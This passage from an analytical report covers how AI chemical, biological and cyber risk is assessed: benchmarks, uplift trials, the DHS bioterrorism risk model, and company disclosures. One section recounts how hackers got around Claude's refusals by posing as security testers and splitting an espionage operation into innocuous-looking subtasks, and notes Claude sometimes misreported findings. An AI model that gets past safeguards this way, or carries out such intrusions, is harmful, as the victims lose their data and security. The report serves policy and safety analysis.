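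Questions of this kind can cover troubleshooting, which is closer to tacit knowledge than textbook facts are. But an expert wrote each one and included the details that mattered. A beginner with a dying cell culture may not notice what is odd about it or know the word for it, and so may never ask the model a well-posed question that it could answer.

#### DualChem

In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test developed with NIST's AI testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 realistic questions, on subjects such as designing and making molecules, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked the questions. By Scale's own figures, about 30 leading models averaged around 50%, and the best scored roughly 67%.

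Scale's lead researcher on the project said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. A question set can't measure this by itself, because no novice takes part. A score of 67% could mean a great deal of uplift if search engines give poor answers to the same questions, or very little if they give good ones. DualChem does provide evidence about safeguards. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when they saw high risk and little benefit.

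The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them. A test can therefore be secret without containing anything classified, and a company without a weapons laboratory can write it. Scale's head of policy also said that the government would have to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This leaves open where officials would get the knowledge to interpret a score of 67%.

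#### STREAM

A score alone doesn't show whether the test was any good. After consulting 23 experts from governments, companies and research groups, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological question sets. Under the standard, developers should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they graded the answers, which safeguards were on, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how people did on the same test. They should also state what result would have led them to the opposite conclusion, which is probably the most useful item on the list.

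STREAM has a sensible rule for dangerous details. The developer leaves them out of the public report and shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which adds its own statement to the report. Outsiders then know that someone independent has seen the evidence, and that reviewer needs a security clearance only if the details are classified. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still report a test that has little to do with making a weapon.

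### From scores to a verdict

Developers have to make decisions based on this mixture of evidence. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards already used on other models.

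The CB-1 finding is compatible with a trial in which earlier Claude models produced no clear uplift, because the newer models are more capable and a company doesn't need proof of danger to take precautions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with expert advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. It describes the general problem as an evidence dilemma, in which models improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to arrive and hard to assess.

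The CB-2 finding depends heavily on the wording of the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a blog post about an earlier model, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had changed the threshold from giving attackers in general significant help to substituting for scarce, world-leading expertise. He considers the new version strictly harder to reach, and thinks Anthropic was wrong to assume that a shortage of leading experts is the only bottleneck that matters. Anthropic called the change a clarification. If Mowshowitz is right, the same test results could have led to a different finding under the older wording.

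Developers of open-weight models often ask an easier question, whether their model is more dangerous than those already available. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta ran public and private question sets, including proxies for work on harmful agents, and found that its model did no better than three other open models, one of them also made by Meta. Reflection used a similar comparison for Beam. Such comparisons fit the idea of uplift, since an attacker could download one of the other models instead. But they can't show whether those models were safe. If every release is 10% more capable than the one before, and each developer calls that difference immaterial, the tenth release will be about 2.6 times as capable as the starting model.

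Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 participants without a science education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used a competing model, Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had only ten people per group and no group working without a model. Reflection lists the small sample and the lack of laboratory work as limitations.

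Another weakness of the marking scheme was that the experts who wrote it deliberately left out several key indicators of a workable plan, so that it wouldn't be hazardous if it leaked. As a result, the graders didn't check for those indicators. Even a test built from unclassified knowledge can be less accurate when its writers leave out details for safety.

### Does the proxy resemble the weapon?

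A proxy should be no harder than the real task, and the laboratory trial probably met that standard for the steps it covered. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified the DNA work and allowed repeated attempts. Over 90% of participants still didn't complete the core tasks.

But this is reassuring only about attackers who need those skills. Someone who chose a different weapon might not have to build a virus, and the trial didn't test making an agent in quantity or spreading it. Hersman and Nelson's objection to tests about pandemic viruses applies here too.

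The trial's participants were also novices, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that AI agents that write code are blurring the distinction between chatbots that help novices and specialised biological models that help experts. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

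A state team is harder to study this way. If experienced scientists already had a 90% chance of success without a model, the model could add at most 10 percentage points, and a trial would need hundreds of teams to measure such a small gain. A model might instead help such a team work faster, keep its work secret or produce something more dangerous. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This is limited evidence about a weapons team, whose problems might differ from those in ordinary research.

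### Would secret knowledge change the verdict?

The number of the 153 participants who grew healthy cells can be counted without classified information. Secret knowledge matters for judging whether success at cell culture would lead to success at making a weapon. A specialist who had read the records of the old US programme might say that the trial tested the right skills, or that most real attempts fail at some later step. The trial's advisory board included national security experts, so the organisers had some advice of this kind, although they published the trial openly.

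Security agencies can't run the real experiment either. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of biological weapons and requires its members to outlaw it. An agency may do defensive research, but it can't have novices build a weapon to see whether a chatbot helps. It has to use proxies too, though unlike outside researchers it can compare them with old records and intelligence about foreign programmes.

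For CB-1, this advantage might confirm the proxies but change little. Anthropic already applies its expanded safeguards, so learning of a secret shortcut would mostly give it another reason to keep them. It could justify relaxing them if the agency reported a secret obstacle, but it would have to trust the agency's claim.

For CB-2, secret knowledge could change the verdict. Anthropic's case relies on the assumption, which Mowshowitz disputes, that a shortage of expertise is what holds back novel weapons. The reasons past state programmes succeeded or failed are good evidence on this question, and some of this evidence is classified. Historians have gathered some of it by interviewing people who worked in the programmes, so a civilian assessor can at least start on the question. But if an agency's files showed that state programmes had plenty of brilliant scientists and failed because nobody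 could organise production, a model that couldn't replace a brilliant scientist might still be dangerous.

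## Intelligence on attackers: the US bioterrorism risk assessment

The laboratory trial measured how much language models help novices, but not how many novices would use that help to hurt people. Estimating that number depends on threat intelligence, which outsiders can hardly reconstruct. A physicist can work out from public sources how a bomb functions, but she can't learn from a textbook what a small group of people is planning.

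In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) converted intelligence about attackers into numbers for a secret assessment of the risk of biological attack. Two years later a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment. It did not involve AI, but anyone who tries to combine a model's uplift with intelligence about attackers will face the same problems.

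### From uplift to expected harm

Suppose that $n$ groups attempt an attack in a given year, and that a model gives each of them an uplift of $u$. The authorities stop a share $c$ of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and each attack that gets through does harm $H$. The extra harm to expect each year because of the model is then

$$\text{added harm} = n \times u \times (1 - c) \times H$$

Consider­ing one group a year, a hypothetical model with an uplift of 2 percentage points would lead to 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 10, extra deaths a year if the authorities stop half of all attacks and each of the others kills 1,000 people. The table compares this model with a second one with half the uplift.

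| Extra deaths expected per year | 1 group tries | 20 groups try |
|---|---|---|
| First model (uplift of 2 points) | 10 | 200 |
| Second model (uplift of 1 point) | 5 | 100 |

Expected harm rises twentyfold from the first column to the second, but the first model is twice as dangerous as the second model in both. A company can therefore tell which model is worse for one kind of attacker without knowing how many attackers there are, but a government needs to know that number to decide whether either model is too dangerous to release.

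If the models help different kinds of attackers, their ranking can depend on how many attackers of each kind there are. Suppose the first model gives novices 2 points and experts nothing, while the second gives novices half a point and experts 5 points. If 18 of the 20 groups are novices and the other two are experts, the first model adds 180 deaths a year and the second adds 95. If only ten are novices, the first adds 100 and the second adds 275. Intelligence on how able the attackers are can therefore matter even to someone who only wants to rank the models.

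### How DHS built the assessment

In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. DHS gave the work to the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the resulting report, which ranked 28 disease agents by the risk each posed. DHS classified the report Secret. Parnell and his co-authors all served on the committee that reviewed it, and most worked at universities.

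Battelle's analysts borrowed their method from nuclear safety. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident by following a chain of failures, such as a pump breaking and then its backup failing, and multiplying the probabilities. The analysts did the same for a terrorist attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a group chooses a certain agent, a 20% chance that it then obtains the agent, and a 50% chance that nobody intervenes. The chance of all three is 1%. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, this path contributes 100 expected deaths.

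The real chains had 17 stages, according to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the committee's review. They began with how often terrorists would start an attack and ended with whether anyone detected it. Each agent had its own tree of possible paths, the largest with 192,928. A typical path had a probability of about one in ten billion and ended in tens of thousands of deaths or more. The analysts added up the paths for each agent. The experts who supplied the probabilities were unsure of them, so the computer solved each tree 500 times with different values.

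Biological attacks are so rare that almost none of these probabilities could come from statistics. They came from expert judgement, and accounts differ on whose it was:

- In a rebuttal of the committee's draft report, DHS (2008) stated that the probabilities for terrorists' choices came from the intelligence community, whose analysts had some information on what terrorists actually do.
- The National Research Council found in the documentation that most of the experts worked for Battelle.
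- Banks, a statistician on the committee, wrote in his slides on the review that the judgements came largely from DHS's own scientists and managers or from CREATE, a research centre on terrorism risk at the University of Southern California.

These accounts may describe different parts of the tree. Intelligence analysts may have judged what terrorists would choose, while Battelle's scientists judged whether the technical steps would work. CREATE confirms that intelligence analysts mainly supplied probabilities for such projects, and adds that some of them felt their time could be better used. It is still unclear how much of the assessment depended on secret intelligence and how much on the opinions of scientists who may have known little about any actual terrorist group.

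### A thinking opponent

The National Research Council committee objected mainly to how the analysts had treated terrorists' decisions. Unlike a pump that fails in a reactor, terrorists can see which defences a government has built and pick a target or weapon that those defences don't cover. DHS had asked experts at the start for the probability of each choice. The committee argued that the analysts should instead work it out from what terrorists want and what they can see.

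The committee pointed out that if scientists discovered that an agent was far more or less deadly than they had believed, none of the probabilities in DHS's tree would change, including the probability that terrorists would choose that agent. The same would be true if someone released an AI model that made one agent much easier to produce. DHS would have had to ask its experts for new numbers.

Parnell and colleagues illustrated the fault with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before the attacks, experts would have given a tiny probability to terrorists flying airliners into the World Trade Center, and an analyst who multiplied that probability by the number of deaths would have called the risk insignificant. The analogy is a little unfair, since a low probability for one plot can be reasonable and the tree adds up all the others. It is more useful for showing that terrorists chose the plot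 because it exploited a weakness, so anyone estimating its probability had to consider that weakness.

#### Why secrecy doesn't solve the problem

Keeping the assessment secret would help in some cases, because terrorists couldn't react to it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who reads the government's ranking and tries the attack it lists as most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be correct even if officials had drawn it up at random. Another attacker might avoid the attacks at the top of the list because he expects strong defenses against them, which would make the ranking wrong.

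But Brown and Cox also show that a secret assessment can mislead. In their example, an attacker must choose between plan A, which has a 30% chance of succeeding, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded and nobody had prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which would save 900,000 of those lives if the attacker used that plan, or lightly for both, which would save 800,000 whichever plan the attacker used. Plan B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so a defender following the standard method would put everything into stopping B.

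Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. He uses it if it will, and otherwise falls back on A. The lives that the defender can expect to save are:

$$\text{preparing for B only: } 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000$$

$$\text{preparing for both: } (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3) \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

The defender should have prepared for both. His estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, and the attacker never saw them, but his mistake was ignoring what the attacker could still learn.

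An attacker could learn such things from a capable AI model. Brown and Cox suggest that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat, because they drop plans that they discover won't work. By their numbers, an attacker who does no research always tries plan B and succeeds 60% of the time. If he can test both plans, he finds 28% of the time that neither will succeed, and gives up. The other 72% of the time he attacks and succeeds. Brown and Cox call this the case with the lowest risk, but a successful attack is more likely than with no research. An agency that counted only attempted attacks would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

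### The other faults and DHS's reply

The committee also objected to the way DHS reported its results. DHS divided each agent's risk by the total, so readers saw only each agent's share. The National Research Council pointed out that these shares would stay the same if a cheap detector cut the deaths from every agent to a third, or if the number of terrorist groups rose from 1 to 20 and the new groups chose agents in the same proportions. Readers therefore couldn't see the effect of the number of attackers, which is perhaps the most important thing that intelligence could contribute.

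DHS replied that its readers had asked for shares. An official from the White House's Homeland Security Council had told the committee that he was satisfied with them, and DHS could easily undo the division. The reply is fair if the only question is which vaccine to buy first, but the shares don't help anyone decide how much to spend on vaccines in total.

Some of the mistakes were more elementary. One formula gave the number of attacks a group would make before somebody stopped it. If the group escapes with probability $\lambda$ each time, the correct answer is

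$$\frac{1}{1 - \lambda}$$

For a group that escapes nine times out of ten, this comes to 10 attacks. The formula in DHS's report gave 1.25, and Battelle's correction gave 91. DHS called the first error typographical and argued that it didn't affect the results, since they were only shares. That may well be true, but officials had still issued a report containing the wrong formula, and visiting academics had to point it out. Classification limits how many people can check a calculation like this.

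DHS didn't accept the main criticism either. It argued that the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and reasoning before giving their probabilities, and so had already taken a thinking opponent into account. DHS said that one committee member had agreed at a meeting that this was possible. It also thought that the committee's alternative models made terrorists too clever, because they assumed that attackers would know which choices do the most damage, something even the US government couldn't always predict after years of research.

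DHS has a point. Planning against a perfectly informed enemy means preparing for the worst case, and the committee itself said its approach would give a conservative estimate. But however carefully the analysts thought about the terrorists of 2006, their probabilities stayed fixed when a defence, a weapon or a technology changed, and DHS's argument doesn't address this.

Secrecy also affected the review. In an interim report, the committee had called DHS's method adequate but incomplete. It said it saw the full classified report only afterwards, and then became much more critical. DHS disputed the timing, saying it had sent copies to the chair and another member about three months before the interim report came out. DHS also complained that the scientists who checked the committee's final report couldn't read the classified assessment, so they couldn't tell if the committee had misdescribed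 it. Outsiders can't read the assessment either, so they can't settle who was right.

DHS publicly promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism* (2008) to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable". It had already added wider economic losses to its 2008 assessment. The argument over method continued in a journal, where *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended the use of such probabilities. Neither side was neutral, since Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS and Brown, who co-wrote the reply to the paper, had sat on the National Research Council committee.

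#### Who used the results

Few of the planners the assessment was meant to help relied on it directly. By 2012 DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), an audit by the investigative office of Congress, examined 12 of the department's plans for responding to such attacks and found that the assessments had directly shaped two of them. For seven others, officials said they had used the assessments as background but couldn't document how. The people who wrote two more said they hadn't known the assessments existed.

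The biological assessment did help identify what scientists didn't know. GAO later reported that DHS's biodefence laboratory based its research agenda mainly on the results and on the gaps the analysts had found. These gaps concerned the disease agents, not the terrorists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, complained that DHS's approach took little account of what anyone knew about adversaries' intentions and abilities. It could help officials choose between responses to a biological attack, but not judge how much to worry about one.

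### The record of intelligence on weapons programmes

Even a better model of terrorists would have required reliable information about them. Intelligence agencies have in the past missed some of those working on biological weapons and wrongly suspected others.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Western agencies suspected this but badly underestimated the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Its scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. US intelligence had, however, correctly concluded that a leak from a military site caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, considered their explanation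 plausible for years. In 1992 he led a civilian team to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that they had been downwind of the site. The team's evidence convinced people outside the intelligence agencies, which had reached the same conclusion years earlier.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo was far less well hidden. It bought equipment in the United States, recruited thousands of followers in Russia and used the nerve agent sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. A US Senate inquiry later that year found that American intelligence agencies hadn't regarded the cult as a threat before the subway attack. Yet a Japanese newspaper had reported on New Year's Day that police had found traces of sarin near its compound.

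In Iraq, the agencies reported weapons that did not exist. Their October 2002 estimate said that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for them, had restarted its nuclear programme, and could build a bomb by the end of the decade, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* on the country. The commission, which President Bush set up in 2004 to find out what had gone wrong, told him in a letter that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The claim about mobile facilities came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Pasechnik, who told the truth, was also a single defector, and an agency often has to decide whether to believe such a source before it can check his claims.

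The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Afghanistan concluded that US intelligence agencies had correctly judged al-Qaeda's ability to cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons to be limited. But they had underestimated how far its biological programme had advanced, and they learned this only after the United States invaded in 2001 and could search the places where the group had worked.

*Commission Cites Intelligence Failures on Iraq's WMD Program* (Kellerhals, 2005), an official news report on the commission's findings, mentions clearer successes by the agencies, on Libya's weapons programmes and the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. But the Arms Control Association, which publishes research on weapons treaties, noted that the commission found US intelligence on North Korea and Iran not much better than on Iraq.

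These cases don't yield an error rate, because governments appoint commissions to investigate failures, while the case of a group that the police quietly broke up may stay classified for decades. But the errors were large. The agencies missed Aum Shinrikyo entirely, and they counted Iraqi stockpiles that didn't exist. Either kind of error completely changes the result of the formula for added harm.

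### What an assessor could do with such information

Intelligence is probably most useful for choosing what to test. If agencies have found a group's notes and know where its members got stuck, a tester can check whether a model would have got them past that point. Question sets and trials with students can't provide this evidence about real attackers, and seized notes are much more reliable than guesses about intentions.

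The intelligence has to reach the tester in a usable form. The commission referred to the agent on which al-Qaeda had made the most progress only as "Agent X". CBS News' *Al Qaeda's Bio Weapons* explained that the commission withheld the name so that al-Qaeda wouldn't learn what the United States knew. A civilian who heard only that some group had made progress with some agent couldn't design a test around it. Somebody with a clearance could instead choose the test for them without giving the reason.

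An agency's report that it knows of no capable group is worth less than it sounds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a group exists, and that the agencies would notice it half the time. If they report nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8} \approx 11\%$$

If the agencies would notice it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. Nobody knows the true detection rate, because a group they missed is discovered only if it attacks or someone later finds its papers.

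Any count of attackers also describes the world before the model's release. A model that makes a weapon look achievable may tempt people who would never have tried, so $n$ can rise along with $u$. No agency has files on people who haven't yet formed a plan, but AI companies may see some of them first in their logs.

Sometimes an assessor doesn't need to know the number of groups. Brown and Cox note that information has no value for a decision it can't change. Suppose a government would restrict any model that added more than 50 expected deaths a year, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example. A model with an uplift of 20 points would add at least 100 deaths even if only one group tried, so officials should restrict it whatever the agencies report. A model with an uplift of a tenth of a point would add at most 10, even with 20 groups. The decision depends on the number of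 groups only for models in between, such as the one with an uplift of 2 points. For those models, an error as large as the one about Aum Shinrikyo or Iraq could reverse the decision.

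## What AI companies learn before the agencies: a hacking campaign and a cryptography discovery

When an attacker uses an AI model online, the company that runs it has records of what the attacker asked and what the model replied. The company also knows what its unreleased models can do. This knowledge isn't classified, but the company decides who else sees it. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies used such knowledge to alert the authorities to a hacking campaign and to weaknesses in encryption.

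### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected sustained suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days the company closed the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

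Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. Their software split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked ordinary. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from exploring a network to breaking into it. Claude did most of the work in between, largely with standard open-source tools. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

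Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If human hackers would otherwise have done all of this themselves, each of them could now do the work of

$$\frac{1}{0.2} = 5 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{1}{0.1} = 10$$

people. The real saving was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, and the hackers had to check its results.

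Neither figure measures uplift. A well-staffed state group might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, only more slowly. Anthropic's records show what the group did with the model. An assessor would also need to know about the group's earlier operations to estimate what it would have done with its baseline tools, and an intelligence agency is more likely than Anthropic to have followed those operations.

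Outside experts doubted parts of Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or code samples, that security teams use to look for the same intruders in their own networks, so outsiders couldn't confirm the attribution to China. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than other users do. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, thought the hackers hadn't invented anything new. Anthropic also corrected its online summary a day after publishing it, changing "thousands of requests per second" to say that the hackers had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

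These objections show that a company's private records have the same weakness as classified ones, since outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. An AI company also has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear, though announcing that spies used one is likely to embarrass it. The objections don't show that the campaign never happened.

Usage records are still unusual threat intelligence. An agency may wait years for a defector or a captured notebook, whereas a company can read a hacker's instructions to its model and close the account during the operation. It can also see where the model failed, then test whether a newer one would succeed. Anthropic now tracks many such cases. Malpedia, a German research database on malicious software, lists 37 labels like GTG-1002 for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

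### The cryptography discoveries

Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects nearly everything people send over the internet. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that US AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use.

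The agencies didn't name the companies or the affected systems, or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, a machine that may one day break much of today's encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publicly backed the government's call to upgrade encryption, but Apple and Amazon did too, so the endorsements don't show which companies made the discoveries.

After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. The NSA sounded more worried in its own press release. It called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

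Both ratings can be right, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them years later. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for this. Let $x$ be the number of years a message must stay secret, $y$ the years until its owner replaces the old encryption, and $z$ the years until somebody can break it. Some messages will be exposed if

$$x + y > z$$

The US government's most important systems have until 2030 to adopt new encryption for exchanging keys, so $y$ is about four years. If these systems carry messages that must stay secret for 20 years, the old encryption has to hold for 24 years, until about 2050. A weakness that nobody can exploit today could therefore be serious. An AI company may know the most about $z$, since its model found the weakness, while the agencies know $x$ and $y$ for their own secret networks.

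#### What outsiders tried to work out

On the same day, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods it had not approved. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that some of these methods protect websites and cryptocurrencies, and that the NSA didn't call any of them broken in its guidance.

Outsiders studied the list for clues, and Soghoian (2026) collected their guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that somebody might have found a way for ordinary computers to attack a common form of encryption based on elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that one such curve was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. Rob Joyce,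 a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The agencies haven't confirmed any of these guesses. Valsorda's method resembles Chuck Hansen's hydrogen bomb contest, in which officials would have revealed a secret by acting on it.

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This is only mildly reassuring, because any such evidence would be in the disclosures that the agencies and companies have kept private.

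#### Anthropic's lattice papers

Two days before the joint statement, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, and many people confused the papers with the statement. A lattice is a grid of points in many dimensions, and some hard problems about lattices form the basis of new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some of these problems.

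Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), and had told the US government before publishing. CIRG explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack gains on older ones as the size of each structured component in the problem grows. The current standards keep that size fixed and increase security by adding more components. At the sizes in use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are already impractical. It would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even against the smallest versions.

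The private discoveries are probably something else. The joint statement was about several companies, and the NSA left the lattice standards unchanged while urging people to adopt them faster.

The lattice papers also show how quickly experts working openly can assess a discovery. CIRG published its first judgement on the day the papers came out, two weeks after its members saw the results, and anyone can check the reasoning. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details of the private discoveries are sworn to secrecy. But the lattice papers were safe to publish because the attack is impractical. Publishing a practical attack might help criminals before anyone could replace the encryption.

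### Who knew first

The second premise of the case for security agencies is that they hold the non-public facts an assessment needs. In both the hacking campaign and the cryptography discovery, as far as the public record shows, companies had important facts first and passed them to the government. Two House Democrats seem to have expected this. On the day the lattice papers came out, they asked for a classified briefing on AI and encryption from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as government officials, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

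Once a company reports what it knows, the agencies know it too, so the premise can become true. But that depends on the company noticing the problem and choosing to report it. An agency that assessed models from its own files alone could have missed the campaign or learned of it only from the victims.

This evidence is incomplete, because an agency that knew first might never say so. Chinese hackers are an obvious target for American intelligence, and the NSA may already have been following the group behind GTG-1002. It may also have already known about the weaknesses in encryption. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can tell whether an agency knew first.

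There is a precedent from the 1970s, when IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government worked out a powerful method of attacking ciphers. They kept it secret after talks with the NSA, which apparently already knew of it. Academics didn't publish the method until around 1990. If something similar happened this time, the NSA knew of the discovery before the companies did, but nobody else could use that knowledge to protect themselves.

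Soghoian shares this worry. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal the security flaws it finds, but he thinks the procedure is biased towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. A company that gives the NSA a discovery can't be sure the agency will use it only for defence.

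### What the agencies can add

A company's records show which accounts were used, but the people using them can lie about who they are, as the GTG-1002 hackers did to Claude. An agency may be able to compare the activity with intercepted messages, informants' reports and earlier attacks. In August 2026 the NSA joined the FBI and the military's Cyber National Mission Force in warning about QTFY, a hacking group that they linked to China. Such attributions can be wrong, and the agencies' record on biological and nuclear weapons is a reason for caution, but a company usually has less evidence.

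Anthropic also sees only the use of Claude. Suppose every AI company investigates accounts that make more than 100 suspicious requests a day. An attacker who sends 240 a day to one company would be investigated, but one who sends 80 to each of three companies would not. Somebody who could combine the companies' records would notice the second attacker too. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA described campaigns by Chinese AI companies to copy the abilities of US models by collecting their answers on an industrial scale. The warning covered several US companies, though the agencies may have learned much of this from the companies themselves. If an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, no company has usage records, and an agency's other sources may be the only way to detect the misuse.

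The agencies also know where secret networks use a particular kind of encryption, what those networks protect and which foreign governments have been collecting the traffic. A company that finds a weakness can explain how an attack works, but it can't judge the damage to systems it isn't allowed to know about. This may be why the agencies and the companies rated the December discoveries together.

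### A centre for pooling what both sides know

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants to make such cooperation permanent. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where company and government staff with security clearances would share information, assess threats and run classified tests of models.

Her main example of what goes wrong without one is from June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, its safeguarded version. Anthropic disputed the decision and said it was prompted by a narrow way around its safeguards. It restored access on 30 June, after an agreement with the government. Hersman thinks both sides made up the rules as they went along because they had no shared facts.

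She would start with biological weapons rather than hacking. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and agencies already exchange at least unclassified information about them. They have no established channel for biological threats, where real cases are rare and much of the intelligence is highly classified. She and Nelson have argued that companies and agencies each lack information the other holds. The two disclosures in this section reached the authorities without such a centre, which fits her view that the information gap is wider in biology.

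Several practical problems shape the proposal:

- Clearances take a long time and would go only to US citizens, while AI companies employ many foreigners. Hersman suggests a small core of cleared experts, one-time briefings for others on particular secrets, and less secret versions of reports that more people could read.
- Export control law can make it a crime to pass on findings about weapons, so a company may find it safer to stay silent. Competition law may also discourage companies from pooling information. She wants legal protection for companies that share in good faith.
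- Companies might fear that the government would use their reports against them. The centre would therefore have rules against using shared data for punitive action by regulators or the police.

Companies would contribute worrying prompts and answers, patterns of suspicious behaviour and findings about their models, but not logs that identify users. This protects ordinary customers but may also remove the details an agency would need to identify an attacker or recognise the same person at two companies.

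Hersman also wants to keep the centre separate from foreign intelligence collection, although it would draw on the NSA's technical expertise. That separation would be hard to maintain after a discovery about encryption. An NSA analyst who learned of a weakness in order to protect American systems would still know about it when the agency wanted to read foreign messages.

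## Testing hacking ability in the open: Britain's cyber ranges

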